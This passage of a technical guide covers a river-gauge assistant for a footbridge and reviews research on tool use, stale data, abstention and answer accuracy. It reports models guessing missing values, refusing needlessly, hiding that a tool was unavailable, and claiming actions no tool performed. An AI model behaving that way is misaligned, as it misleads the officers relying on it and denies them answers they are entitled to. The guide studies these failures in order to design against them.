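Text models also choose badly whether to search. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, with and without web search. The scores below measure factual accuracy, and the figures in brackets show how often the model searched.

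| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but on the wrong questions, so it gained nothing. When GPT-OSS-120B already gave a good answer from memory, searching made the answer worse 32% of the time. No real system could match the last column, which requires seeing both answers before choosing. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found similar mismatches between when models needed a tool and when they used one, in 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8–41.8% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

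These text studies used questions that a model might be able to answer unaided. A model can't answer a question about today's river level without live data, so a builder has no reason to let it decide whether to look up the level. Software can fetch the gauge reading whenever a question concerns the bridge. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) warns that the fees for needless calls add up, but missing a gauge lookup does far more harm than making an unnecessary one.

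### Whether the model asks when something is missing

A call also needs the right arguments, and the user may not have supplied them. Developers often cite *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) as a test of how models handle this. Some of its conversations omit a value or a function that the model needs, and the model is supposed to ask for it. But Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scoring program skips the turn where the model should ask, so a model isn't rewarded for asking or penalized for guessing on that turn.

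Liu and Han rescored 223 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the necessary information was available. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, the best average of seven models. The official scoring ranked it sixth on the same items. When they told gpt-5.4 not to ask questions, the rate at which it acted without a necessary value doubled from 11.4% to 22.8%, yet its official score on that category rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. A builder who relies on the leaderboard may therefore choose a model that guesses missing values.

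These figures cover only actions that change something, such as placing an order. They exclude 134 pairs in which the missing information affected only a lookup or a login. A lookup that uses a guessed value does no damage by itself, but it can return a genuine record for the wrong gauge.

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), six models scored 0.72–0.90 overall for choosing the right function and arguments, and 0.50–0.91 on 34 requests that lacked a required argument. Some models asked for clarification. Others picked the most plausible meaning, which raised their scores on clear requests and lowered them on ambiguous ones.

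Models differ just as widely in how often they ask the user questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), each model worked through 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks and could ask the user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

### Queries the model writes

Most research on generated database queries concerns SQL, the standard query language. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported that Google's system scored 80.04% on BIRD, a widely used test, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%. BIRD lists a score of 92.96% for human data engineers and students.

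Those scores depend on an unreliable answer key. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of 498 audited BIRD examples. The researchers then corrected a separate sample of 100 questions and retested 16 systems. One system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first. A score of 80% on the original test could therefore understate or overstate how often a system is right.

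Many questions also allow more than one correct calculation. The week's highest river level could mean the highest single reading or the highest daily average. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tested four models on 204 questions of this kind. The models could usually produce either calculation when asked for it. When the question left the choice open, they returned both in only 15–58% of the tests where they could produce both, and often did not mention having made a choice. The paper proposes first checking whether a question leaves a choice open, then answering each version in a separate call. This raised the share of open questions that received every version by 29–63 percentage points.

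Longer conversations are even harder. In *BIRD-INTERACT*, where requests are ambiguous and have follow-ups, GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in one setting and 17.00% in another. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

Open web search adds the problem of finding the source. *DRAMA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works through the question of which US national park had the highest visitor spending in 2023. The answer is in a 13-page table in a 68-page PDF. The table has seven columns of numbers and lists 433 sites, of which only the 63 with "NP" in their names are national parks. The paper's system finds such files, turns them into tables and then runs a calculation. It got 86.5% of 200 tasks right at a cost of $0.05, while OpenAI's research agent got about one-seventh as many right and cost over six times as much. Hu and colleagues wrote both the test and the system, and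 kept only questions with a single clear answer. The method suits annual statistics but is a poor choice for the footbridge, because a search may return an old copy of the gauge's page and the town already knows which service holds the reading.

### The other Mill Lane gauge

A lookup can return the right record, no record, or a plausible record of something else. Suppose the agency has two gauges called Mill Lane, one beside the footbridge and one ten miles upstream. At 14:15 the upstream gauge reads 2.41 m and is also rising by 0.12 m an hour. An assistant that fetches this record calculates that the river is 0.69 m below the limit and will reach it at 20:00, but the river will reach the limit at the bridge at 16:25.

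The officer has little chance of noticing the error. The reply gives the expected gauge name, a recent time, the right unit and a good quality flag, and if the officer opens the record, it shows 2.41 m. That is an ordinary river level, so it doesn't stand out as a missing record would, or a flow of 38 cubic metres a second reported as a level. A faithfulness check would also pass the answer.

Near matches like this are common in database work, and they caused most of DataGemma's wrong values. *DRL* (2026) examined 50 generated queries whose results differed from the reference. Forty were model errors, and six of those used the wrong table or subject area.

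*ABISS* (2026) tested questions that the database could not answer, including some about an unrecorded relationship between two things. When models had no list of question types to guide them, they still wrote queries for about a third of the questions in two of the unanswerable categories. Of those queries, 78% returned rows, so the user would see a plausible answer. When the relationship was missing, the models mostly linked the two things through another connection in the database.

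People also put coordinates in the wrong order. Jin and Zhu examined a question about the weather near latitude 26.75, longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The human-written reference query swaps the two numbers, so it searches north-western Ukraine instead.

The best protection is to look gauges up by station number instead of by name. Software can store the station number for each bridge and reject any record whose coordinates are more than a few hundred metres from the bridge. The reply should also give the gauge's location, because an officer who read "Mill Lane, ten miles upstream" would immediately notice the mistake.

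### Empty results, failures and partial records

*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) points out that an empty result can mean either that the data do not exist or that the query was too strict. *DRL* has an overly strict query in its own answer key. This reference query selected only records with the status "COMPLETED" and returned nothing, apparently because no record had that status. A gauge query that requires the flag "good" would fail in the same way if the agency writes "G".

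The assistant should therefore run a wider query before telling the officer that there are no readings. It can check whether the station exists and whether it has sent anything in the past day. If there are readings up to 09:30 and none since, the gauge has probably stopped reporting, and the officer needs to know that.

A failed lookup is different because it doesn't show whether a reading exists. In *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026), the model receives the rejected query, the error message and a description of the tables, and has two attempts to repair the query before the system generates a new one. This helps when the query is faulty, but not when the service is down. The system can then only resend the same request, and each retry adds to the data age.

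Researchers have paid much less attention to services that time out, so a builder has to choose how long to wait and how many times to retry. The software should put a plain notice of the failure into the model's context. OpenAI's tests with a disabled search tool showed that models do not always tell the user when a tool is unavailable.

A record may also be incomplete. Without an observation time, a reading of 2.84 m is no use for deciding about the bridge. If the unit is missing, 2.84 could be in feet, which would be only 0.87 m. If the quality flag is missing, the assistant can still report the value with a warning. If the earlier readings are missing, it can report the level but not when the river will reach the limit.

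### Answering from inadequate material

Retrieval often returns material that is related to the question but does not answer it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this with documents and the models of that year. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements of sufficiency on 93% of 115 examples.

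Models declined fewer questions once they had documents.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of that fall is desirable, because the documents often held the answer. But when they did not, wrong answers could become more common. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the work, reports that Google's smaller Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. If live data have a similar effect, an assistant given yesterday's river level may be more likely to mislead the officer than one given nothing.

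Models were still right on 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Most of those answers probably came from what the models had learned in training, but some questions were easy to guess. Joren and colleagues note that a yes-or-no question offers an even chance. The odds are better for "Can the bridge stay open?" because the bridge is open on most days. An assistant that always said yes without checking the data would usually be right and would fail only during floods, so a builder should test the assistant on records from flood days.

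Joren and colleagues advise against always abstaining when the context is insufficient, because models were often right anyway. They combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own confidence and abstained when the result fell below a chosen threshold, which raised accuracy by 2–10% on the questions answered. For live readings, it is better to abstain whenever the context is insufficient, since a model with no reading can be right only by luck.

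Another response is to keep searching. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* describes a system that repeats its search until the context is sufficient. It might find a server's identification number in one place and use it to look up the server's specifications in another. An assistant could similarly find a station's number and use it to look up the station's reading.

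A sufficiency check would probably not detect that a record came from the wrong Mill Lane gauge. Joren and colleagues deliberately count a context as sufficient even if the answer it supports is false, and the upstream record supports a plausible answer.

### Wrong answers and needless refusals

An assistant can also fail by refusing too readily. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, tested whether 16 open models could tell if a set of documents answered a question, failed to answer it or contradicted itself. They replaced the real names in 2,391 questions with invented ones so that the models could not rely on memory.

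With instructions alone, most models scored close to 33%, the level of chance. Small models tended to answer everything, while some larger ones refused too often. Across four styles of prompt, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1 handled 97% of the unanswerable questions correctly but only 41% of the answerable ones. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity reached at most 91% accuracy, so this activity often indicated whether the documents were adequate even when the model's reply did not.

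The exception was gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model tested. It scored 82% with the best prompt, the same as with the classifier. But it was allowed up to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) for its response, while the others were allowed 64, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Prompting may work better with current reasoning models than the averages suggest. Shi and colleagues' drug study supports this, since the newer models in it reliably abstained when told to. The classifier also needs access to a model's internals, which most commercial services do not provide.

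*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) trains models to decide when to abstain based on what they know and what they have retrieved. If only the model's memory holds the answer, the training favours answering from memory and ignoring the documents. If neither source holds it, the training favours "I don't know" and penalizes even a correct answer, because it would be a lucky guess. For live readings, this again means answering if the record contains the value and abstaining otherwise.

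They also score abstention in two ways, by the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines and by the share of its refusals that are justified. If the bridge assistant declines too few unanswerable questions, it invents readings. When it refuses without justification, the officer has to walk to the river for a reading the assistant could have given.

The right balance between refusals and wrong answers depends on how bad each one is. As in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, answering is worthwhile only when *p*, the probability of being right, is above a threshold. If the penalty is *r* for a needless refusal and *L* for a wrong answer, that threshold is 1 − *r*/*L*. Suppose a refusal means the officer has to walk ten minutes to read the gauge board, and the town considers a wrong level 50 times as bad. The assistant should then answer only if it is more than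 98% likely to be right. The formula omits the risk that an officer who receives too many refusals may stop asking. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports correct answers, refusals and wrong answers separately, so each organization can apply its own penalties.

For a single gauge reading, *p* depends mostly on whether the record is the right one and is complete. Ordinary software can check both, so the decision to answer or refuse doesn't have to depend on the model's confidence.

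| Case | How the software recognizes it | What the assistant does | Example reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | One complete record, with the station number stored for the bridge | Gives the value, place and time, then any projection | "The footbridge gauge read 2.84 m at 14:15." |
| Ambiguous | More than one station, quantity or period fits the question | Asks, or gives each value with a clear label | "There are two Mill Lane gauges. Do you mean the one by the footbridge or the one ten miles upstream?" |
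| Absent | The service responds, and a wider query confirms that there is no current reading | Says so and gives the time of the last reading, without estimating the present level | "The footbridge gauge has sent nothing since 09:30. Check the gauge board before deciding." |
| Failed | An error, a timeout or a record without essential fields, even after retries | Says that the lookup failed and the level is unknown | "I couldn't get a usable reading from the gauge service, so I don't know the current level. Check the gauge board." |

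## Keeping the data current during a conversation

A gauge reading in the conversation does not update as the river rises. The assistant's 14:40 reply, "The gauge read 2.84 m at 14:15", remains in the model's context, so if the officer asks "Still all right?" at 16:40, the model can answer from that old reading. If the river had kept rising at 0.12 m an hour, it would by then be near 3.13 m, and the bridge should have closed 15 minutes earlier.

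The model can't tell from the text whether two messages are two seconds or two hours apart unless software adds timestamps. *ChronoState* (2026), a study of how to supply models with elapsed time, points out that real-time sensing systems also need a trusted clock, because the order in which text arrived is not enough to judge whether a reading is current.

### Observation, publication, retrieval and use

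Four times matter for any reading.

| Time | At the footbridge |
|---|---|
| Observation | The gauge measures 2.84 m at 14:15 |
| Publication | The agency's service makes the reading available at 14:20 |
| Retrieval | The assistant fetches it at 14:40 |
| Use | The officer acts on the answer, at 14:40 or later |

Data age is the time from the first of these to the last. The retrieval time is the easiest for software to record, but it shows only when the system fetched the data. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026) describes a page on Stirling Council's website that gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers in catered accommodation as £8.86. The payment had been £9.95 since June 2025. A chatbot that fetched the page after that but before the council corrected it would have recorded a recent retrieval time for an outdated figure.

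The assistant cannot control when a user acts on its reply. An officer who reads the 14:40 reply, goes into a meeting and acts on it at 15:30 is using a reading from 14:15, which is by then 75 minutes old. The assistant should therefore state in each reply when it stops being valid.

A forecast needs different treatment from an observation because it has both a time of issue and a time it refers to. Suppose the agency predicted at 09:00 that the river would stand at 2.95 m at 18:00. At 14:40, software that mistakes 18:00 for an observation time will calculate a negative age, which no maximum age limit will reject. The assistant's own projections can also go out of date. If it says at 14:40 that the river will reach 3.10 m at about 16:25, the predicted time will have passed by 16:40.

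### Delays before the reading arrives

Suppose the footbridge gauge measures the level every 15 minutes but transmits only once an hour, at 20 past, to save its battery. The 14:20 batch ends with the 14:15 reading, so the officer gets that reading at 14:40. Looking up the level more often would not help, because no newer reading is available until the next batch at 15:20. Just before then, the 14:15 reading is 65 minutes old and the river may have risen 0.13 m since.

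A cache, which stores earlier results so that software can reuse them to save time or fees, can add to the delay. If the assistant's gauge tool keeps copies for 30 minutes, a copy made at 15:19 could still supply the 14:15 reading at 15:49, when the reading is 94 minutes old. The agency's website may have its own cache, which could add further delay. For a safety decision, the tool should bypass its own cache and calculate the reading's age from the observation time.

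Time zones can make an old reading look newer. Suppose the town is on summer time, an hour ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the agency publishes local times without naming the zone. Software that treats these times as UTC will convert 14:15 to 15:15 local time. At 14:40 the reading seems to come from the future, which the software should treat as an error. By 16:40 the reading is 145 minutes old but seems to be only 85, and nothing looks wrong. The reverse mistake, treating UTC times as local, makes readings look an hour too old and causes needless refusals. A record that includes the offset from UTC, such as 14:15+01:00, prevents both mistakes.

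### How well models judge when to look again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models decide whether to call a tool again. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios. In each conversation, the assistant has already used a tool, and the user then asks something that the earlier result could answer if it is still accurate. The user might repeat a question or ask the assistant to compare two items it looked up at different times.

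GPT-4o wrote the conversations based on the researchers' examples, and the researchers then checked each one by hand. Each conversation has three versions that differ only in the gap before the last question.

| How fast the information changes | Example | Average gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes, 3 days, 3 months |
| Moderately | Tide height | 3 minutes, 3 hours, 3 days |
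| Quickly | Live weather sensor | 3 seconds, 3 minutes, 3 hours |

At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions, deciding whether the assistant should call the tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions with a clear average judgement, so the test leaves out the cases that people found difficult.

The score averages how often a model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't, so guessing, always calling and never calling all score 50%. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most 1–4 percentage points, and nothing for most models.

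Most models called the tool more often in both kinds of case when given timestamps. They also called it more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may use the number of turns as a rough sign of how old the information is. That would be a poor guide for the duty officer, who asks two short questions two hours apart.

Letting models reason before answering made little difference. The reasoning of six Qwen3 models contained a timestamp in less than 4% of cases, and any word about time in only 9–16%.

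A general instruction to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt, with example rules for when to call again, substantially improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few of the others. Further training worked better. The researchers trained five open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, to prefer the choices people had made, and all five improved greatly on scenarios left out of the training. Those scenarios included tide heights and live weather sensors, so a builder who can train a model has some reason to expect a similar improvement with a river gauge.

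TicToc measures agreement with people's preferences, which is only partly relevant to the bridge. Its score penalizes needless and missed calls equally. A model that called the tool every time would score 50%, but would be safer for the officer than one that scored 65% and sometimes reused an old level.

### Newer models

More recent models readily look up the time but don't always act on it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five such models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*. In a typical case, a user has booked a health check for May 6, and the assistant's notes say to fast beforehand and rest early. On June 5, the user returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The assistant has a clock tool, but its notes don't show whether the user attended the health check.

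When the request didn't include the date, the four models that showed their reasoning checked the clock in 105 of 112 conversations resumed after the appointment. Even so, 42 of the 92 replies that the researchers could classify treated the appointment as still to come. The researchers also examined 346 replies in which the model had the date from the clock or the request. In 116 of them, the model noted in its reasoning that the appointment had passed but still treated it as upcoming in its reply.

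The researchers then tried supplying more of the answer. The table compares the same cases with only the clock tool and with added information.

| Information added | Cases | Wrongly treated as upcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Current date in the request | 118 | 71 → 28 |
| Result of a clock lookup | 124 | 73 → 32 |
| Both dates, and whether the appointment had passed | 123 | 73 → 0 |

Adding the elapsed time barely helped in TicToc, whereas the error disappeared in this last row. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a model told "2 minutes passed" must still decide whether two minutes is too long, while a model told that the date has passed doesn't have to make that judgment. This suggests that software for the footbridge should tell the model whether a reading has expired, as well as how old it is.

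That may cause a different error. When Su and colleagues told models that an appointment's date had passed, 54% of the replies included wording associated with a completed appointment, although nobody had recorded the outcome. That count includes hedged wording, so it overstates the problem. Still, a bridge assistant told only that its reading has expired might similarly say that the river has passed the limit.

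The error rate also varied widely between models. With the clock reading available, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 cases and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21, so a builder should repeat such tests after every change of model. The study used invented conversations in Chinese with gaps of at least 30 days, and it tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

*Words to World* (2026) tested some of those companies' models on a related skill, carrying out timed actions in a simulated home that keeps changing. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 of 15 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex met them on 8 with either the Astra or the Sol model. If the officer asks for another check at 16:00, ordinary scheduling software should start it.

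### Outdated figures from public chatbots

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked for outdated answers by asking leading public chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, assessed the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and asylum support. Two of the five criteria, timeliness and consistency, relate to the age of the data. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines timeliness as giving current information and recognizing when knowledge may be out of date, and consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and to different wordings.

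Full Fact found that chatbots answered many of the questions reliably but sometimes presented outdated information as current or failed to recognize that a policy or figure had changed. It also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one chatbot that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The charity warns that outdated answers have real consequences when they concern people's rights or entitlements.

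Chatbots can repeat misinformation even after fact-checkers publish a correction. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles on the subject.

These tests score a chatbot's answer as a whole, so they can't show whether an outdated figure came from the model's memory, an old web page or a cached copy. The benchmark's questions mostly concern policies and figures that stay the same for months. An answer to one of these questions that changes from one day to the next is usually wrong, but a river level that stays the same across a chatbot's answers may be out of date.

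### A maximum age for each reading

For the question of whether the bridge can stay open, a reading is useful until the river could have risen from the recorded level to the limit. If *h* is the level in the reading, *H* the closing level and *r* the rate of rise, then

maximum age = (*H* − *h*)/*r*

For the 14:15 reading, the maximum age is about 2 hours and 10 minutes, so the reading can't support "open" after about 16:25. The maximum age depends on the level as well as the gauge. At the same rate of rise, a reading of 1.50 m would be usable for more than 13 hours, and a reading of 3.08 m for 10 minutes.

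The second case arises when the officer asks again at 16:40. The latest batch, sent at 16:20, ends with a reading of 3.08 m from 16:15.

| What the assistant does at 16:40 | Reading used | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the earlier reading | 2.84 m at 14:15 | "Yes, the river is 0.26 m below the limit." |
| Fetches the latest reading without checking its age | 3.08 m at 16:15 | "Yes, but only just. The river is 0.02 m below the limit." |
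| Fetches the latest reading and applies the rule | 3.08 m at 16:15, expired at 16:25 | "I can't confirm that the river is below 3.10 m. At a steady rise it passed that level at about 16:25." |

The first two replies are wrong if the rise has been steady, so a new lookup is sufficient only if the reading is recent enough for the remaining margin.

Software should enforce the rule, since the tests above give little reason to trust a model's own judgement. On every message in a conversation about the bridge, even a vague one like "Still all right?", the software should fetch the latest record and calculate its age. It can then mark the reading "valid until 16:25" or "expired" before passing it to the model, and block any reply that uses an expired reading to say the bridge can stay open.

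The software must also handle old readings that remain in the conversation. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that ordinary retrieval returned both the old and current values of a fact and could not distinguish between them. A fixed rule that removed the old value cut the resulting errors to about zero. The rule took about 2 seconds, compared with 16–24 seconds for methods that used a language model to rank or verify the results. The bridge assistant needs its earlier readings to calculate the rate of rise, so its software should keep them and label them as superseded.

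The simple formula fails if the rise speeds up. If heavy rain doubles the rate to 0.24 m an hour at 14:45, when the river is at 2.90 m, the river will reach the limit at 15:35, 50 minutes before the reading is due to expire. The formula also sets no maximum age when the river is steady or falling, although rain could make it rise.

A safer version replaces the current rate with *r*max, the fastest rise the town considers plausible. It also allows for *e*, the gauge's possible error, and *c*, the time needed to close the bridge:

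maximum age = (*H* − *h* − *e*)/*r*max − *c*

Suppose the fastest rise on record is 0.30 m an hour, the gauge is accurate to 0.02 m, and closing the bridge takes 15 minutes. The 14:15 reading then stays valid for 33 minutes, until 14:48. The assistant can still answer "open" at 14:40, but after 14:48 it has no valid reading until the 15:20 batch arrives, so someone has to read the gauge board. With these figures, an hourly gauge's readings stay valid until the next batch only when the river is at or below 2.68 m. Above that, the town needs more frequent transmissions or a person at the river.

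Even the safer rule assumes that the reading was right when the gauge took it. If weed had jammed the gauge, as in the earlier example, a steady rise from the true level of 3.05 m would have reached the limit at 14:40, when the officer first asked. The rule would also fail if a storm made the water rise faster than the fastest rise on record.

Other kinds of data need different rules. A share price can jump at any moment, so there is no maximum rate of change from which to calculate how long it stays usable, and the assistant should fetch it again for each use. An official payment rate may hold for years and then change overnight, so its age is a poor guide to whether it is still current. The software should instead check whether the government has issued a new rate. If the officer asks what the river level was at 14:15, the assistant can use the 2.84 m reading however old it is.

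## Getting the retrieved values into the answer correctly

Even if the assistant has fetched the 14:15 record from the right gauge, and the reading is recent enough to use, the answer can still be wrong. The model might mistake what the number refers to, copy a value from the wrong row, miscalculate, or fail to mention that the river is rising. How software presents the data affects how likely some of these mistakes are.

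### What the record should state

A river level is a height above a reference point. The town measures its 3.10 m limit from the gauge's zero mark, but a record may give heights above sea level instead. If the zero mark were 41.20 m above sea level, the 14:15 reading would appear as 44.04 m, and anyone comparing that with 3.10 m would notice the problem. The mistake is harder to spot in low-lying country. If the zero mark were 0.35 m below sea level, the same reading would appear as 2.49 m. A model that compares 2.49 m with 3.10 m will conclude that the river has 0.61 m left to rise and will reach the limit at 19:20, almost three hours later than the correct estimate.

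| | Bad record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mill Lane | Mill Lane gauge beside the footbridge, with its station number |
| Level | 2.49 | 2.84 m above gauge zero |
| Rise | 0.03 | 0.12 m an hour |
| Time | 14:15 | 14:15+01:00, with the date |
| Quality | (blank) | Good |
| Closing level | (not given) | 3.10 m above gauge zero |
| Margin | (not given) | 0.26 m below closing level |

The 0.03 in the bad record is the change since the previous reading, 15 minutes earlier. A model that treated it as an hourly rate, and also used the wrong reference point, would estimate that the closing level was more than 20 hours away. Software should convert the level to the same reference point as the limit and leave the other figure out of the context, so that the model can't use the wrong one.

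The blank quality flag could mean that the gauge has no known fault or that nobody has checked it. *JTON* (2026), a proposal for a compact data format, points out that CSV files, which separate values with commas, can't distinguish a blank cell from a missing value. Writing "not checked" in full is safer. Lee and colleagues designed the SAGE sleep assistant so that software does this kind of tidying before any question arrives, converting all times to the user's time zone and storing measurements in a form the database can calculate with.

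None of the studies below measured mistakes about units or reference levels, so the advice on those rests on reasoning rather than test results.

### Named fields and tables

For a single reading, named fields are better than a sentence because ordinary software can check each field before the model sees it. For several readings, the builder must also choose a table format. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, tested six formats with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,089 synthetic tables, mostly small, average accuracy was about 0.81 in five of the formats and 0.78 in LaTeX. CSV was the most compact, at 149 tokens per table compared with 392 for HTML.

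The structure of the table mattered far more than its format. On real tables with merged cells and several levels of headings, HTML, LaTeX and the researchers' own format all scored about 0.29. The gap between real and synthetic tables partly reflects the choice of questions, because the researchers kept a synthetic question only if two small models had already answered it as expected. But accuracy also fell on synthetic tables with merged cells and layered headings. A builder will probably gain more from giving each column one plain heading than from changing the format.

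*TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON, which repeats the field name beside every value, did slightly better overall than Markdown and LaTeX, which give the headings once. However, JSON did worse on questions that needed values from several rows. This suggests putting the latest reading in named fields and earlier readings in a plain table.

### How often models misreport correct data

Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (*ToolHACE*, 2026) measured how often models hallucinate after a tool has returned its data. They took 2,500 conversations that included a tool's output, removed the final answer, and had four open models write a new one. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. After discarding unusable replies, they counted 2,155 of the remaining 9,163 answers (about 24%) as hallucinated.

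| Error | Share of the 2,155 | Share of all answers | Possible example at the footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out needed information | 33% | 7.7% | "The gauge read 2.84 m at 14:15," with no mention of the rise |
| Adds unsupported content | 30% | 7.0% | "Levels like this are normal for the time of year." |
| Refers to an action no tool can perform | 23% | 5.5% | "I've asked the bridge team to stand by." |
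| Contradicts the data | 14% | 3.3% | "The gauge read 2.48 m at 14:15." |

Contradictions were the rarest type, at about one answer in 30. Omissions were more than twice as common, and a user is less likely to notice them because everything in the answer may be true. Omissions are not hallucinations in the usual sense, and without them the rate falls to about 16%.

Language models labelled the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-4.7 each read the question, the tool's output and the answer. GPT-4o then reviewed every answer that both had flagged and a random 15% of those on which they disagreed. The 24% is uncertain because GPT-4o didn't review most of the disagreements.

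The judges also saw only the first 2,500 characters of the tool's output, so a correct statement based on a later part could have looked unsupported. They had no list of the available tools, and their instructions described the third type of error as adding facts that the output did not support, which is nearly the same as the second. It is therefore safer to combine the two types and say that about half of the faulty answers added something unsupported.

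All four models were small, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the Qwen models. There seems to be no equivalent count for frontier models, so it is unknown how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would make these mistakes with the same data. When Gemini 1.5 Pro cited tables in the DataGemma study, about 99% of its statistical claims were accurate, but that figure does not count omissions.

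*TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to live data. It gave nine models access to weather, map and news services during simulated conversations with distressed users. A language model then checked whether each factual claim came from the user or a tool. The share of factual content with no such source ranged from 11% to 71% without tools and from 7% to 58% with them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 65% to 21%. Tool use was optional, so the remaining errors include facts the models never looked up as well as data they misreported. None of the nine was a current frontier model.

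### How well detectors find the errors

Ivanov and colleagues also tested programs that look for such errors. They scored them with F1, which combines precision, *p* (the share of flagged items that are real errors), and recall, *r* (the share of real errors that the detector flags):

F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*)

If 16 answers contain errors and a detector flags 10 answers, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62, or 62 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. The main test was stricter because it was span-level, so the detector had to mark the faulty words. A marked passage counted only if the words it shared with the passage that was actually faulty made up at least 75% of the words in either passage.

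| Detector | All marked errors | Contradictions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6, with instructions only | 66–68 | 51–56 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE examples | 79 | 72 |

The prompted models were weakest on contradictions, which matter most when the answer is a river level. The trained detector did much better, despite being a very small model. But detectors trained on other collections of hallucinations did not transfer well, and the best of them scored 47.

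These scores may overstate how well the detectors would find natural mistakes. The researchers created most of the errors in the test by editing answers or tool outputs, and a trained detector can learn to recognise the editing. For example, 99% of the examples that offered an impossible action ended with a sentence starting "Would you like". The researchers removed this clue, but others may remain. For a gauge reading, ordinary software can compare the number in the reply with the number in the record, which is simpler and more reliable than either kind of detector.

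### Long tables and series

A single record contains few numbers for the model to confuse. But if the officer asks how today's level compares with the past month's, the context could include 2,880 readings, one for every 15 minutes. At about 15 tokens a row, those readings would take up about 43,000 tokens.

Accuracy tends to fall well before a table is large enough to fill the model's context. In *RUST-BENCH* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B became steadily less accurate as tables grew from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, especially beyond 35,000–50,000. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) also found a substantial drop in accuracy when models read long tables directly, while database queries remained competitive on long tables with a regular structure.

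Trouble finding the right rows explains only part of this. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on four tasks and found that longer input lowered performance even when a model could retrieve everything relevant and the researchers had removed all distractions. All these results come from models of 2025 or earlier, so newer models may handle longer inputs before their accuracy falls.

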